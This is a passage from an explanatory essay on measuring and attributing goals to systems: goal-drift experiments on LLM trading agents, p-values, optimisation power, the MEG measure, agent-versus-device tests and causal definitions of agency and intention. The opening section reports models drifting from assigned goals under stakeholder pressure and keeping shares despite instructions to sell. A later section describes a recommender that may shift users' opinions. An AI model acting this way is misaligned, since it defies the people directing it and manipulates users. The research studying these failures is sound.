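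The researchers compared each model with itself in an undisturbed run, a more demanding baseline than random trading. If a model put 80% of its budget into the right shares when undisturbed and 60% in a test run, its drift score was 0.2. The researchers counted a negative difference as zero and averaged the scores over 20 pairs of runs. This makes small scores hard to interpret. A model that did 0.1 better than its baseline in half of the runs and 0.1 worse in the other half would average 0.05 without having drifted overall.

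In one set of runs, lasting 30 quarters, the models received news about successful competitors and emails from dissatisfied stakeholders, but no direct order to change their goal. When the instructions only stated the goal, all four models drifted. When the assigned goal was profit, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, and the two stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most. When it was emissions, the scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. Drift was much lower when the instructions added that this was the model's "one and only goal" and that it should ignore the other goal.

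Some of the drift may therefore have come from interpreting unclear instructions. A human fund manager who kept getting such emails might also conclude that the firm wanted something else. This would fit the researchers' observation that messages appealing to helpfulness, for example towards pension funds, worked better than blunt demands for change.

A second set of runs tested temporary goals. The model was to maximise profits until the fund reached a certain size, and then switch to cutting emissions, which was the real goal throughout. Arike and colleagues were looking for early signs of what they call intrinsification, in which a system adopts a means to its goal as a permanent goal. The profit phase lasted up to 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens, and the researchers scored the model on the ten quarters that followed. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of only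 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases did not drift in any of 240 runs, though in the hardest conditions it kept a few shares it should have sold.

When there were no hostile messages, Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost only low-emission shares after the switch, as it should have. But the longer the profit phase had been, the more of its old high-emission shares it kept, despite instructions to sell them. It had the goal of cutting emissions during those ten quarters if judged by what it bought, but only in part if judged by what it owned at the end.

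Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the profit phase with equally long filler text, the models drifted much less, apart from Haiku's failure to sell, so distance from the original instructions wasn't enough to explain the drift. When they replaced the models' own past replies with meaningless sentences, drift rose with the number of such replies. This suggests that the models were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour, but most of the relevant correlations weren't statistically significant. In another test, GPT-4o mini did better when it continued a history written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet than when it continued its own, and Sonnet bought some wrong shares after continuing a history written by GPT-4o mini.

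Infants do something similar in a well-known experiment. After repeatedly finding a toy at place A, an infant watches someone hide it at place B but still reaches for A. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, interpret this as a failure of coordination among the infant's goals and patterns of movement, rather than as the absence of a goal. The same interpretation could apply to a model that keeps buying profitable shares after the switch. An observer could test this by reminding the model of its instructions. If the model then sells the old shares at once, it probably still had the goal in the dormant sense, though it wasn't pursuing it.

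There is some evidence against this charitable reading for the weakest model, GPT-4o mini. At the end of the runs that combined the switch with hostile messages, the researchers asked each model what its goal was. GPT-4o mini usually named a goal close to profit, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did.

All four models are now old, and Arike and colleagues advised against using their test to compare later ones, because Sonnet's nearly perfect record showed that the test was too easy. They also studied only goals given in the prompt, not goals a model might have acquired in training. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), which builds on their published code, concludes that pressure from the context can still undermine an agent's goals.

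## How large a difference counts as significant

Under the comparative definition, a system had a goal only if it advanced that goal *significantly* more than the baseline would have. "Significantly" can mean that the difference is unlikely to be due to luck, that it is large, or that it matters to someone. People who agree on all the numbers can therefore still disagree about whether the system had the goal.

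Suppose a company's AI agent stores a million files a year, each on one of two equally good servers, and last year it put 502,000 of them on the eastern server. An agent choosing at random would put at least that many there about once in 30,000 years, so the evidence that this agent favours the eastern server is very strong. But the effect is small. The agent chose the eastern server only 0.2 percentage points more often than expected from random choice, a hundredth of the 20 points needed to meet a threshold of 0.2. Whether the difference matters also depends on the observer. If a spy can read everything on the eastern server, the 2,000 extra files matter a lot to the customers who own them, but not to the company's accountant, because both servers cost the same.

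By contrast, the mouse that got the cheese eight times in ten beat random choice by 0.3 per choice. That is a large effect, but ten choices are weak evidence.

The threshold θ concerns the size of the effect. The formula compares true probabilities of success, and someone who knew those would not need to ask whether the effect was due to luck. An observer usually has only a record of what happened, so they must also judge how strong the evidence for the effect is.

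### Chance and the ten choices

If a mouse chooses at random, all 1,024 sequences of ten hits and misses are equally likely. Of these, 45 contain eight hits, 10 contain nine and one contains ten, so the probability of at least eight hits is 56/1,024, or 5.5%. Many researchers call a result statistically significant if this probability, the p-value, is below 5%. By that convention, eight hits are not quite significant, but nine would be, with a p-value of 1.1%. An observer who would have been equally ready to report that the mouse avoids cheese must also count the sequences with two hits or fewer, which doubles the p-value for eight hits to 11%.

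Failing the test doesn't show that the mouse chose at random. The usual 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 44% to 97%, so its true advantage could be anywhere from slightly below zero to nearly the maximum of 0.5. If the mouse kept up the same rate for a hundred choices, its advantage would still be 0.3 per choice, but the probability of doing that well by luck would be less than one in a billion.

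When two routes were equally short, Arghal and colleagues' model took the one with the useless key in 67.3% of runs. If the 100 runs were independent, a model indifferent to keys would take that route at least that often in fewer than one in a thousand such experiments. The model also reached the marked square about four percentage points less often with the key present, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. The results are therefore good evidence that the key attracts the model, but poor evidence that this attraction makes it fail more often.

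Non-significant results can also mislead. Arghal and colleagues found that rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference to the model's performance. They compared its performance on 300 grids before and after each change with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether the gains and losses balance. With that many grids, the test would probably have detected a large effect, but it could have missed a small one.

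### Optimisation power

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky converts this kind of probability into bits, counting one bit for each halving. The mouse's record shows 4.2 bits of optimisation power (log₂(1,024/56)).

Since this is a p-value on another scale, it also grows with the length of the record. Eighty hits in a hundred choices amount to 31 bits. A reader's comment on *Measuring Optimization Power* describes a machine that solves a puzzle with eight possible states. The machine shows three bits of optimisation power the first time and six bits after solving the puzzle again, though it hasn't improved at puzzles. The commenter suggests dividing by the number of attempts. That works for a machine that always succeeds, but the mouse's figure still falls from 0.42 bits per choice over ten choices to 0.31 over a hundred, at the same success rate.

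Bits measure neither importance nor difficulty. Yudkowsky imagines a switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed, and setting it correctly takes a single bit. Another reader points out that an AI system whose only goal is to stop a certain coin from landing heads can never show more than about one bit. This holds even if the system vaporises the coin and then builds a huge structure around a star to power its checks that the coin is gone.

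A third reader compared the difficulty of two ways of producing ten million bits. If all the bits have to be the same, there are only two solutions, so finding one takes 9,999,999 bits of optimisation. If the bits have to form a pleasant song, there are far more solutions, so the figure is lower, although the song is much harder to write. Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems easy only because we immediately see a short program that does it. For someone who could only try random strings, it would be harder than writing the song.

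A further objection, which matters more for goals, is that a p-value describes how well a random mouse would do but not how well a mouse with the goal would do. Suppose mice that want cheese find it 99% of the time. Such a mouse is then about ten times less likely than a mouse choosing at random to miss exactly twice in ten tries. A record with two misses is therefore evidence against the goal, even though random mice rarely do so well. To take this into account, an observer needs the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the record if the system has the goal divided by its probability if the system doesn't.

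### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a measure from MacDermott and colleagues, builds on this comparison. It measures how much better an observer can predict a system by supposing that it pursues a goal than by supposing that it acts at random. This requires a prediction of what a system with the goal would do. Predicting that it always takes the best action would be too strict, because a single miss would then rule out the goal.

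They therefore make one prediction for each level of success a system could have. Among all policies with a given expected utility, they choose the most random one, meaning the one with the highest entropy. This way they assume nothing about the system except how well it does. For example, a mouse could get the cheese 80% of the time by always succeeding when the cheese is on the left and succeeding 60% of the time when it is on the right, but the most random way to reach 80% is to succeed at the same rate on both sides.

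For a single choice, the maximum entropy policies have the form

π_β(d | s) = exp(β · E[U | d, s]) / Σ_d′ exp(β · E[U | d′, s]).

Here s is what the system observes, d is an action, and E[U | d, s] is the expected utility of that action. The sum in the denominator runs over all available actions and makes the probabilities add up to 1. β is the rationality parameter. If β is 0, all actions are equally likely. As β grows, the policy chooses better actions more often, and at infinity it always chooses the best one. If β is negative, worse actions are more likely.

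MEG compares the best of these predictions with a uniform guess:

MEG = max over β of E_π [ Σ ( log π_β(D | s) − log(1/n) ) ].

The sum runs over the system's decisions, D is the action it takes, n is the number of available actions, and E_π is the average over the system's actual behaviour. The first logarithm increases with the probability the model assigned to the action the system took.

The mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time has an MEG of 0.19 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With utilities of +1 and −1, the model mouse goes towards the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β), which is 0.8 when β is ln 2, or about 0.69. The average logarithm of the predicted probability is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. A uniform guess scores ln 0.5 = −0.69, and MEG is the difference between the two scores. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese has an MEG of 0.69 nats.

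These figures measure the size of an effect by how fast evidence builds up. At 0.19 nats per choice, the record becomes 20 times as likely under the goal-seeking model as under random choice after about 16 choices on average. For a mouse that succeeds 51% of the time, this takes about 15,000 choices.

When an observer has a record of the system's behaviour but not its policy, MacDermott and colleagues replace the average over the system's behaviour with an average over the record. The ten choices then give 1.93 nats in total, so the record is 6.9 (e^1.93) times as likely under the best-fitting model as under random choice. They describe this estimate as unbiased, which is true if the observer fixes β in advance but not if the observer estimates β from the same record. A mouse that chooses at random should score zero, but it gets exactly five hits in ten only a quarter of the time, and every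 other result gives a positive score. Its average score over ten choices is 0.53 nats. The error per choice is negligible in long records, but in short ones an observer can easily mistake it for a weak goal.

### What MacDermott and colleagues proved

Multiplying a utility function by any number except zero, or adding a constant to it, leaves MEG unchanged. If cheese is worth 2 instead of 1 and missing it −2 instead of −1, the best β is half as large and the prediction is the same. The comparative definition lacks this property when it uses expected utility, and so does a simpler score that keeps β fixed. With β fixed at 1, doubling the utilities for a mouse that never misses would raise the average log probability from −0.13 to −0.018, and the mouse would seem more strongly directed at cheese only because we had changed the scale.

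MEG ranges from zero, for a uniformly random policy, to the sum of log n over all decisions, where n is the number of options at each decision. For ten choices between left and right, the maximum is 6.9 nats. A system reaches the maximum if its policy is the only best one or the only worst one. Larger problems have higher maximums, so scores from different tasks aren't directly comparable. MacDermott and colleagues also show that MEG is zero for anything the system can't influence, as in the earlier example of the mouse in a maze without cheese.

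They also prove a theorem about intermediate goals. If a system's decisions affect a final outcome only through intermediate variables, and nothing else links the decisions to that outcome, then the system is at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate variables as towards the final outcome. Suppose a jay stores food in October, and the food lasts until January with probability 0.9 in a dry place and 0.4 in a damp one. If having food in January is worth 1, we can write a utility function for October alone that gives 0.9 to a dry store and 0.4 to a damp one. Every policy has the same expected utility under both functions, so we can predict from the October goal anything we can predict from the January one. An observer who suspects a distant goal therefore doesn't always have to wait for the outcome.

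A mouse has to be on the correct side to get the cheese, but a mouse that always gets it ends up on each side half the time. It scores 0.69 for getting the cheese and zero for being on a particular side. The theorem doesn't apply here because its condition about other links isn't met. The position of the cheese affects both where the mouse goes and whether it succeeds there. The theorem does apply if the intermediate variables include the position of the cheese.

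### Computing the score

To compute MEG for a known goal, an algorithm starts with some value of β and finds the model's policy for that value by working backwards from the last decision. It then subtracts the model's expected utility from the real system's and adds a multiple of the difference to β. For the 80% mouse, the model's expected utility at β = 0 is 0, and the mouse's is 0.6. If we add the whole difference, β becomes 0.6 and the model's expected utility rises to 0.54. The next step raises β to 0.66, and further steps bring it closer to 0.69. The algorithm can't get stuck at a lower peak because the quantity being maximized has only one.

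If the observer doesn't know the goal, MEG is the highest score for any utility function in a chosen class. MacDermott and colleagues suggest this for a content recommender that we suspect is changing its users' preferences, when we don't know in which direction. A neural network can represent the utility function, and the algorithm adjusts the network and β together. The search can get stuck below the highest score, so it gives only a lower bound on MEG.

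MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but the squares between them are a cliff. Wind pushes the agent one square further up than intended with probability 0.3. The goal square is worth 10, each cliff square −10 and every other square −1.

In one experiment, they took a policy that normally makes the best move and made it err with a fixed probability:

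| Probability of error | MEG for the environment's reward | MEG for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |

Both scores fall as errors become more frequent, as they should. But even when errors occur only a tenth of the time, the score for the real reward is less than a tenth of the score for the best function found. This is probably because a maximum entropy policy avoids mistakes more when they lose more reward, whereas these policies made errors regardless of how much reward they lost, including near the cliff. A utility function that penalizes the cliff less therefore predicts them better. An observer who relied on the higher score would attribute the wrong goal to a policy that was mostly pursuing the real reward.

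In the other experiment, the policies were optimal, but the goal covered between one and four squares. MEG with respect to the reward was 37.8 for one square, 21.4 for two, 16.8 for three and 18.9 for four. MacDermott and colleagues explain that an easier goal provides less evidence of deliberate pursuit, because more policies do well at it. That seems right as a general tendency, although the score rose between three squares and four. The score for the best function found stayed between 32 and 35, since the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal described its behaviour well. With one goal square, this score was 34.3, lower than the 37.8 for the known reward, probably because the search sometimes missed the best function.

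### Limits of the measure

MEG depends heavily on which variables the observer chooses. Every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for a goal about its own actions, given enough utility functions to choose from, so MacDermott and colleagues see little point in computing a language model's score for the text it writes. If the observer leaves out the variable the system's goal is about, the score may be misleadingly low. Coarse and fine descriptions of the same outcome can also give different scores.

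MEG also depends on the situations a system happens to encounter. Two mice may have the same policy except at the first junction, where one enters a corridor with many chances to get cheese and the other enters an empty one. Their MEG scores can differ greatly. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that testing systems under interventions might help, but leave this to later work. They also expect that calculating MEG will take too much computation in complicated environments.

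Everitt and colleagues, one of whom also worked on MEG, later objected that the measure equates being goal-directed with doing well and ignores differences in ability. How serious this is depends on what the mouse is modelled as observing. A mouse that always follows a nose that is right 60% of the time scores only 0.02 if it is modelled as observing the cheese. If it is modelled as observing only a smell, following the smell is the single best policy, and the mouse scores the maximum of 0.69. The 80% mouse from the earlier comparison, which usually follows a nose that is right 85% of the time, then scores 0.44. Everitt and colleagues' measure ranks the two mice in the same order. So MEG can allow for poor senses, but less easily for poor planning, because planning isn't an observation.

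Rajcic and Søgaard raise a problem about systems that respond to each other. In their example, two mice compete for the cheese while watching each other. Each mouse's best decision depends on the other's, so the arrows in the causal model form a loop, and MEG requires a model without loops. Game-theoretic methods can handle such loops, but the computation they need grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. An observer could instead apply MEG by treating the second mouse as part of the environment, with a fixed policy, although the prediction may fail once that mouse changes its behaviour.

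### Agents and devices

MEG compares a goal only with random behaviour, but a system that isn't pursuing a goal may still behave in a very orderly way, as a clock does. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) makes a stronger comparison. It calculates the probability that a system is an "agent", which acts to achieve some goal, rather than a "device", which follows a direct rule from inputs to outputs, such as "if there is a wall in front, turn".

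They start with a probability of 1/2 for each. The probability that the system is an agent, given a record, is then

P(agent | record) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device),

where M_agent is the probability of the record averaged over all candidate agents, and M_device is the same for devices. The candidate agents make errors at some rate, and Orseau and colleagues treat every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely beforehand.

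The test used a small grid with four coloured balloons, so there were four candidate goals. The candidate devices reacted to what was in front of them and to their own last move. When the system went straight to a balloon, the record of its moves was about 900 times as likely for an agent as for a device. A system that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counted as an agent, because the route was hard to produce with a simple rule. Systems that ran in circles or followed walls counted as devices.

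In another run, the system went towards one balloon and then changed course for the green one. It was almost certainly an agent if the candidate agents could switch goals, but almost certainly a device if they had to keep the same goal throughout.

The method divides all the probability between agents and devices, so it can't show that a system is neither. It gave a system that moved at random for 100 steps a 92% probability of being a device, although neither explanation was good. A model that gave each of the four directions equal probability would have made the recorded moves about 20 times as likely as the device model did.

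We can apply the same method to the mouse's ten choices. For an agent whose goal is cheese, the probability of the record is 1/(11 × 45), or 1/495. The rival is a device that responds one way to a smell from the left and another way to a smell from the right, with an unknown error rate for each. The cheese was on each side five times, and the mouse went towards it four times out of five on both sides, so for the device the probability of the record is (1/30)², or 1/900. The probability that the mouse is an agent is then 65%. The agent does better only because it has one unknown error rate instead of two.

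A longer record does little to distinguish the agent from the device. If the mouse succeeds 80 times in 100, split evenly between the sides, the record is about 23 million times as likely for the agent as for a mouse that chooses at random, but only five times as likely for the agent as for the device. The second ratio is small because "go towards the smell" and "get the cheese" lead to nearly the same behaviour in this maze.

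Orseau and colleagues see thermostats as a similar borderline case, since the goal "keep the temperature near the setting" is about as simple as the rule that achieves it. Their clearer example is the neural network that suggests moves in AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. The network can play well without searching ahead, so it is a reactive system. But describing it as a device takes an enormous list of numbers, which is far longer than the statement that it wants to win.

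The comparison also depends on how an observer penalises complexity. Orseau and colleagues discuss penalising a device for the computing time it needs. This could give agents an unfair advantage, because the method doesn't count the computing time needed to work out their best actions, and everything might then look like an agent. The researchers suggest compensating by doubling the penalty for the length of an agent's goal, but this is one of many possible corrections.

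McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, doubt that anyone can separate agents from non-agents like this even in principle. They prove that a policy is deterministic exactly when it is the only optimal policy for some combination of environment and goal, so every deterministic device is also a perfect agent for some goal in some environment. Orseau and colleagues can tell agents from devices only because they first list a few goals, such as four balloons, and a class of simple devices.

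Biehl and Virgo's *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) examines a system's physical workings instead of comparing predictions. A POMDP is a decision problem in which an agent sees only part of the situation. A system passes the test if its workings are consistent with having beliefs about the hidden part and acting optimally on them. It either passes or fails, so there is no threshold to choose. But the observer has to know how the system works inside, and an agent that sometimes acts against its own beliefs fails.

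### Starting probabilities

A likelihood ratio determines how much observers should change their minds, but their conclusions also depend on the probabilities they started with. Suppose a mouse that wants cheese could have any success rate from 0.5 to 1, with all rates equally likely. The ten-choice record is then about four times as likely for such a mouse as for one that chooses at random. An observer who started with a probability of 1/2 that the mouse wanted cheese ends at 80%. One who started with 1/11, perhaps because most mice in this laboratory have just eaten, ends at 29%.

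The assumption about success rates matters as much as the starting probability:

| Assumed success rate of a mouse that wants cheese | Likelihood ratio against random choice | Final probability, starting at 1/2 | Final probability, starting at 1/11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 80%, chosen to fit the record | 6.9 | 87% | 41% |
| Anything from 50% to 100% | 4.0 | 80% | 29% |
| Anything from 0% to 100% | 2.1 | 67% | 17% |
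| 99% | 0.09 | 9% | 1% |

The mouse did the same thing in every row. The ratio is highest when the assumption fits the record best, but an observer who picks 80% after seeing eight hits in ten has used the same evidence to choose the assumption and to test it.

Some measures have a starting probability built in. Xu and Rivera assume that a policy is equally likely to come from the reward-seeking pool or the random one. A score of 9 corresponds to a probability of 90% only under that assumption. If only one policy in eleven came from the reward-seeking pool, the same evidence would give a probability of 47%.

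Whether depending on a starting probability makes an attribution subjective is a separate question. In practice, researchers should report the likelihood ratio so that readers can combine it with their own starting probabilities.

### Testing many goals

The p-value of 5.5% applies to one goal named in advance. Suppose an observer tests twenty independent goals on a mouse that chooses at random, and accepts any goal with at least eight hits in ten. The chance that at least one goal passes is 1 − (1 − 0.055)²⁰, or about 68%. An observer who then reports only the successful goal will seem to have found evidence that the mouse has a goal.

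A common remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of tests. With twenty goals, each p-value has to be below 0.25% instead of 5%. Nine hits in ten are no longer enough, and only a perfect record passes. This is stricter than necessary if the goals overlap, as cheese and food do, because they tend to pass or fail together. The observer has to count every goal they would have been willing to report, including those they noticed in the record but never formally tested. Trying several intervals or baselines also adds to the number of tests.

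Methods that use starting probabilities similarly penalize additional candidate goals, because they divide the probability among them. In the comparison with a device that reacts to smells, the probability that the mouse was an agent was 65% when cheese was the only candidate goal. Adding "go to the right" as a second, equally likely candidate lowers the probability to 52%, because the mouse went right only five times in ten. Yudkowsky makes the same point about assuming that a mind is present. An observer uses some of the evidence to work out what the mind wants and some to work out how capable it is, and only the remaining predictive success supports the assumption.

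### What a convention can settle

Researchers could agree on a p-value cutoff of 5%, a θ of 0.2, a standard list of goals and a rule for correcting for the number of tests. These choices are partly arbitrary, since a mouse at 5.5% is hardly different from one at 4.9%. But agreeing on them in advance stops people from adjusting them to get the answer they want, and little information is lost if they also publish the numbers.

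No convention can make a starting probability correct, but more evidence makes it matter less. If the mouse succeeds 80 times in 100, even an observer who started at one in a million ends at about 98%, provided that random choice is the only alternative. The alternative an observer considers still matters, because ninety more choices in the same maze hardly help to distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that follows smells. To tell them apart, an observer needs a different situation, such as a maze in which the smell comes from an empty box and the mouse has had time to learn where the cheese is.

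A convention also can't decide how much a goal matters, because people have different things at stake, and this should affect how sure they need to be before they act. Suppose the mouse lives near a larder, and failing to protect the larder from a cheese-seeking mouse would be ten times as bad as protecting it unnecessarily. The observers should then protect it if the probability that the mouse wants cheese is above 1/11, so the one who puts it at 80% and the one who puts it at 29% should both do so. If the two mistakes were equally bad, only the observer at 80% should. Neither observer should change their estimate because of the stakes, which aren't evidence about what the mouse wants.

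## Whether the outcome is due to the system

A computer that runs a weather simulation all night also warms its office. Suppose the office is above 20 °C by morning with probability 0.9. If the computer had executed random instructions instead, it would soon have crashed and sat idle, and the probability would have been 0.2. The difference is 0.7, so under the comparative definition the computer had the goal of warming the office.

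The do(...) in the formula doesn't prevent this. It excludes outcomes that merely accompany what a system does, like the cheese that arrived on the days when the mouse ran on its wheel, but the computer does produce the heat. The random baseline cancelled out the mouse's footprints because a mouse moving at random leaves just as many. It doesn't cancel out the heat, because a crashed computer gives off much less. Comparing the simulation with other long calculations would cancel out the heat, but only an observer who already regards the heat as a side effect would think to choose that baseline.

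Causing an outcome is therefore not enough to make it the system's goal. The system must also have acted as it did because of that outcome.

### Breaking the link

One way to test this is to break the link between the action and the outcome and see whether the system acts differently. If an engineer vents the computer's hot air outside, the simulation no longer warms the office, but the computer keeps running as before. If the engineer puts a finished forecast on the disk, a program that checks for one will stop. The forecast therefore looks like a goal and the warmth like a side effect.

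Kenton and colleagues use this idea to define an agent as a system that would follow a different policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change it if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water as well as anything could, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

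The words "if it learned" matter because the test is fair only if the system has a chance to find out about the change. A mouse will run towards cheese behind a sheet of glass until it bumps into the glass, and this doesn't show that it was after something other than the cheese.

### A graph of mechanisms

Kenton and colleagues make the test exact by distinguishing variables from the mechanisms that set them. In their example of the mouse on an icy floor, the variables are the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. The mechanism behind the choice is the mouse's decision rule, the one behind the position is how often the mouse slips, and the one behind getting the cheese is where the cheese tends to be. Pushing the mouse to the left once changes a variable, while making the floor more slippery for many trials, so that the mouse can get used to it, changes a mechanism.

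The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the variables, and find a way to measure and set each variable and each mechanism.
2. Draw the arrows. For every pair, hold everything else fixed, vary one member and see whether the other responds. If the mouse starts slipping three times in four instead of one time in four, choosing right yields the cheese with probability 0.3 instead of 0.7. The mouse should switch to choosing left, so an arrow runs from the slipping to the decision rule. Another runs from the location of the cheese to the decision rule, since moving the cheese also makes the mouse switch.
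3. Find out which arrows reflect something the mouse values for its own sake. Suppose the experimenter hands out cheese by tossing a coin, wherever the mouse ends up. The mouse now has no reason to respond to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. Getting the cheese has no further effects in this graph that an experimenter could cut off, so that arrow survives. It must also pass a second check, which is to disappear when the mouse's choice no longer affects its position. An arrow that passes both checks is "terminal".
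4. Read off the agents. A terminal arrow starts at the mechanism of something the agent values and ends at the mechanism of one of its decisions. Decisions and valued variables that terminal arrows connect belong to the same agent.

In the mouse example, the procedure identifies the choice as a decision, the cheese as the goal and the position as a means. In the computer example, there is no arrow from the way calculation affects the temperature to the program's rule, so warming the office is neither a goal nor a means.

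Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct graph under certain assumptions. The most demanding assumption is that every agent chooses optimally in every situation the experimenter creates. If any of the assumptions fails, the procedure can still find decisions, but it may also mislabel other things as decisions.

The method is most useful when it isn't obvious what counts as a side effect. People worry that recommendation systems push users towards extreme opinions because extreme users are easier to predict. One proposed remedy rewards the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that changing those opinions doesn't increase the reward. Kenton and colleagues point out that whether this works depends on where the model of the user comes from. If the company builds it from past clicks, then the way recommendations change people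 affects the data, the data affect the predicted clicks, and those affect what the system learns to recommend. The system's rule then responds to how its recommendations influence people, which suggests that this influence is more than a side effect. An ordinary causal graph, which leaves out mechanisms, looks the same whether or not the rule responds in this way.

The main objection is that someone must choose the variables before the procedure can start. If an observer leaves the cheese out of the graph and keeps the mouse's position, the procedure labels the position as what the mouse values. If the observer leaves out the mouse's choice, the procedure labels the position as a decision. Kenton and colleagues accept that these labels are meaningful only relative to the chosen variables, and that choosing coarser or finer variables may affect whether the procedure finds an agent.

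They do advise that it should be clear how to measure and change each variable, that its values should cover every possibility without overlapping, and that no variable's value should logically rule out a value of another. This advice excludes muddled graphs but doesn't require an observer to include cheese. Two observers can follow all of it and still get different answers, which is relevant to whether goal attribution can be objective.

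### The thermostat and the air conditioner

Under the comparative definition, Levine's thermostat got the opposite goal when someone connected it to an air conditioner. Under the definition from Kenton and colleagues, it was never an agent, because its rule stays the same whatever the thermostat is connected to.

This test avoids the strange result that a change of wiring reverses a goal, and it may not matter that the test denies the thermostat a goal. But the test seems too strict, because it also excludes systems that matter more. Kenton and colleagues note that most programs trained by reinforcement learning fail it, because their policies stop changing when training ends. Suppose a program has learned to play chess very well, and someone changes the rules so that checkmate loses the game. If the program keeps delivering checkmate, the test implies that it was never trying to win, even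 in the games it played under the old rules.

Kenton and colleagues respond by considering the system together with the process that created it. If the thermostat's designers had known that it would control a cooler, they would have designed it differently, so the thermostat together with its creation process is an agent. The same goes for a trained program together with its training. They consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

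But this makes the test too lenient. A factory would make wider caps for wider bottles, so a bottle cap together with its factory also passes. The goal we find this way is the designer's, not one that explains what the system itself does.

The *CoinRun* program shows why it is important to distinguish a program from its training. *The Reasons that Agents Act* reports that training on levels with coins in many different places produces a program that goes for the coin. The training process therefore adapts to where the coin is, although the program from the original training just runs to the end of the level. An observer who treats the program and its training as one system cannot describe what went wrong.

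A better question may be how many changes a system can cope with. A thermostat that reversed its heating signal whenever that signal seemed to make the room colder would still work if connected to an air conditioner, but probably not if connected to a motor that opens the window. According to Levine, an agent that kept succeeding across such rewirings would need a model of the world to track what each mechanism does. An observer would then have good reason to attribute a goal to it, though there is no obvious number of rewirings a thermostat must handle to count as an agent.

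### Intention and the garage fire

Philosophers and lawyers distinguish what people intend from what they merely foresee. In an example from *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance money. He knows the fire will also destroy his neighbour Alice's car, and it does.

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) requires that a person who intends an action had at least one alternative and expected none of the alternatives to be better. Someone having an epileptic seizure has no alternative, so they don't intend to have it. Roughly, a person intends an outcome if they wouldn't have acted had the action not affected that outcome.

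Suppose the insurance money is worth 100 to Bob and the garage 40, and his regret about the car counts as −5. Burning the garage is then worth 55 to him, and leaving it alone is worth 0. To test an outcome, we suppose that it will happen even if Bob does nothing, and see whether he would still light the fire:

| What happens even without a fire | Value of burning | Value of not burning | Would Bob still burn it? |
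|---|---|---|---|
| Neither outcome | 55 | 0 | Yes |
| He gets the insurance money | 55 | 100 | No |
| Alice's car is destroyed | 55 | −5 | Yes |

Bob intended to get the money but not to destroy the car. The definition in *The Reasons that Agents Act* builds on the earlier one, so it leads to the same conclusion. Under its simplest version, an agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would be just as good as the one it chose, provided that other action were guaranteed to cause the same outcome.

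Testing one outcome at a time can fail when a person has several reasons to act. Suppose Bob also hates Alice, so that the loss of her car is worth 60 to him. Burning is now worth 100 + 60 − 40 = 120. Not burning would be worth 100 if he were sure to get the money anyway, and 60 if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway. He would light the fire in either case, so by this test he seems to have intended neither outcome. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner raise the same problem with a man who plants a bomb to kill two people, when either death would be reason enough for him to plant it.

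The solution is to test the outcomes together. If both were guaranteed, not burning would be worth 160 and Bob would stay at home. He therefore intended both, provided no smaller set of outcomes would have kept him at home. Without this condition, we could also count the smoke as intended.

The two definitions differ when luck plays a part. A surgeon who removes part of a patient's lung intends to affect whether the patient lives, but if the patient dies, the surgeon didn't intend that. According to *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner deal with this by requiring an intended outcome to be the best one that the action could produce. But if Bob's insurer usually pays 100 and occasionally pays 150 by mistake, the best possible outcome is 150. The requirement then implies, absurdly, that when Bob receives the usual 100, he didn't intend to receive it.

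*The Reasons that Agents Act* avoids this by counting an outcome as intentionally caused only in circumstances where the agent's choice mattered. Bob intentionally causes the payment of 100 in the usual case, where he gets it only because of the fire. He doesn't intentionally cause it if lightning would have burned the garage down that night anyway.

Bob can still be to blame for the car. Lawyers also use the term "indirect intent" for side effects that were almost certain. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure blameworthiness separately from intent, by how much more likely the action made the outcome than an alternative would have, and they reduce it if the alternative was burdensome. If the fire had a 90% chance of destroying the car, and leaving the garage alone would have been safe and easy, Bob's degree of blameworthiness is 0.9. The comparative definition uses almost the same calculation,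 but it averages over random alternatives instead of using the one that makes the most difference. It therefore comes closer to measuring what a system is to blame for than what it was trying to do.

Definitions of intention also handle mistakes better, because they use the agent's own beliefs. Philosophers discuss the case of Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, gets so nervous that he loses control of the car, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. Louis didn't intend to kill his uncle in that way, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. Similarly, the drone with the faulty map intends to deliver a pizza to a customer, not to leave it on a highway. The disadvantage is that an observer needs to know what the system believes and values, and its values are usually what the observer wants to find out.

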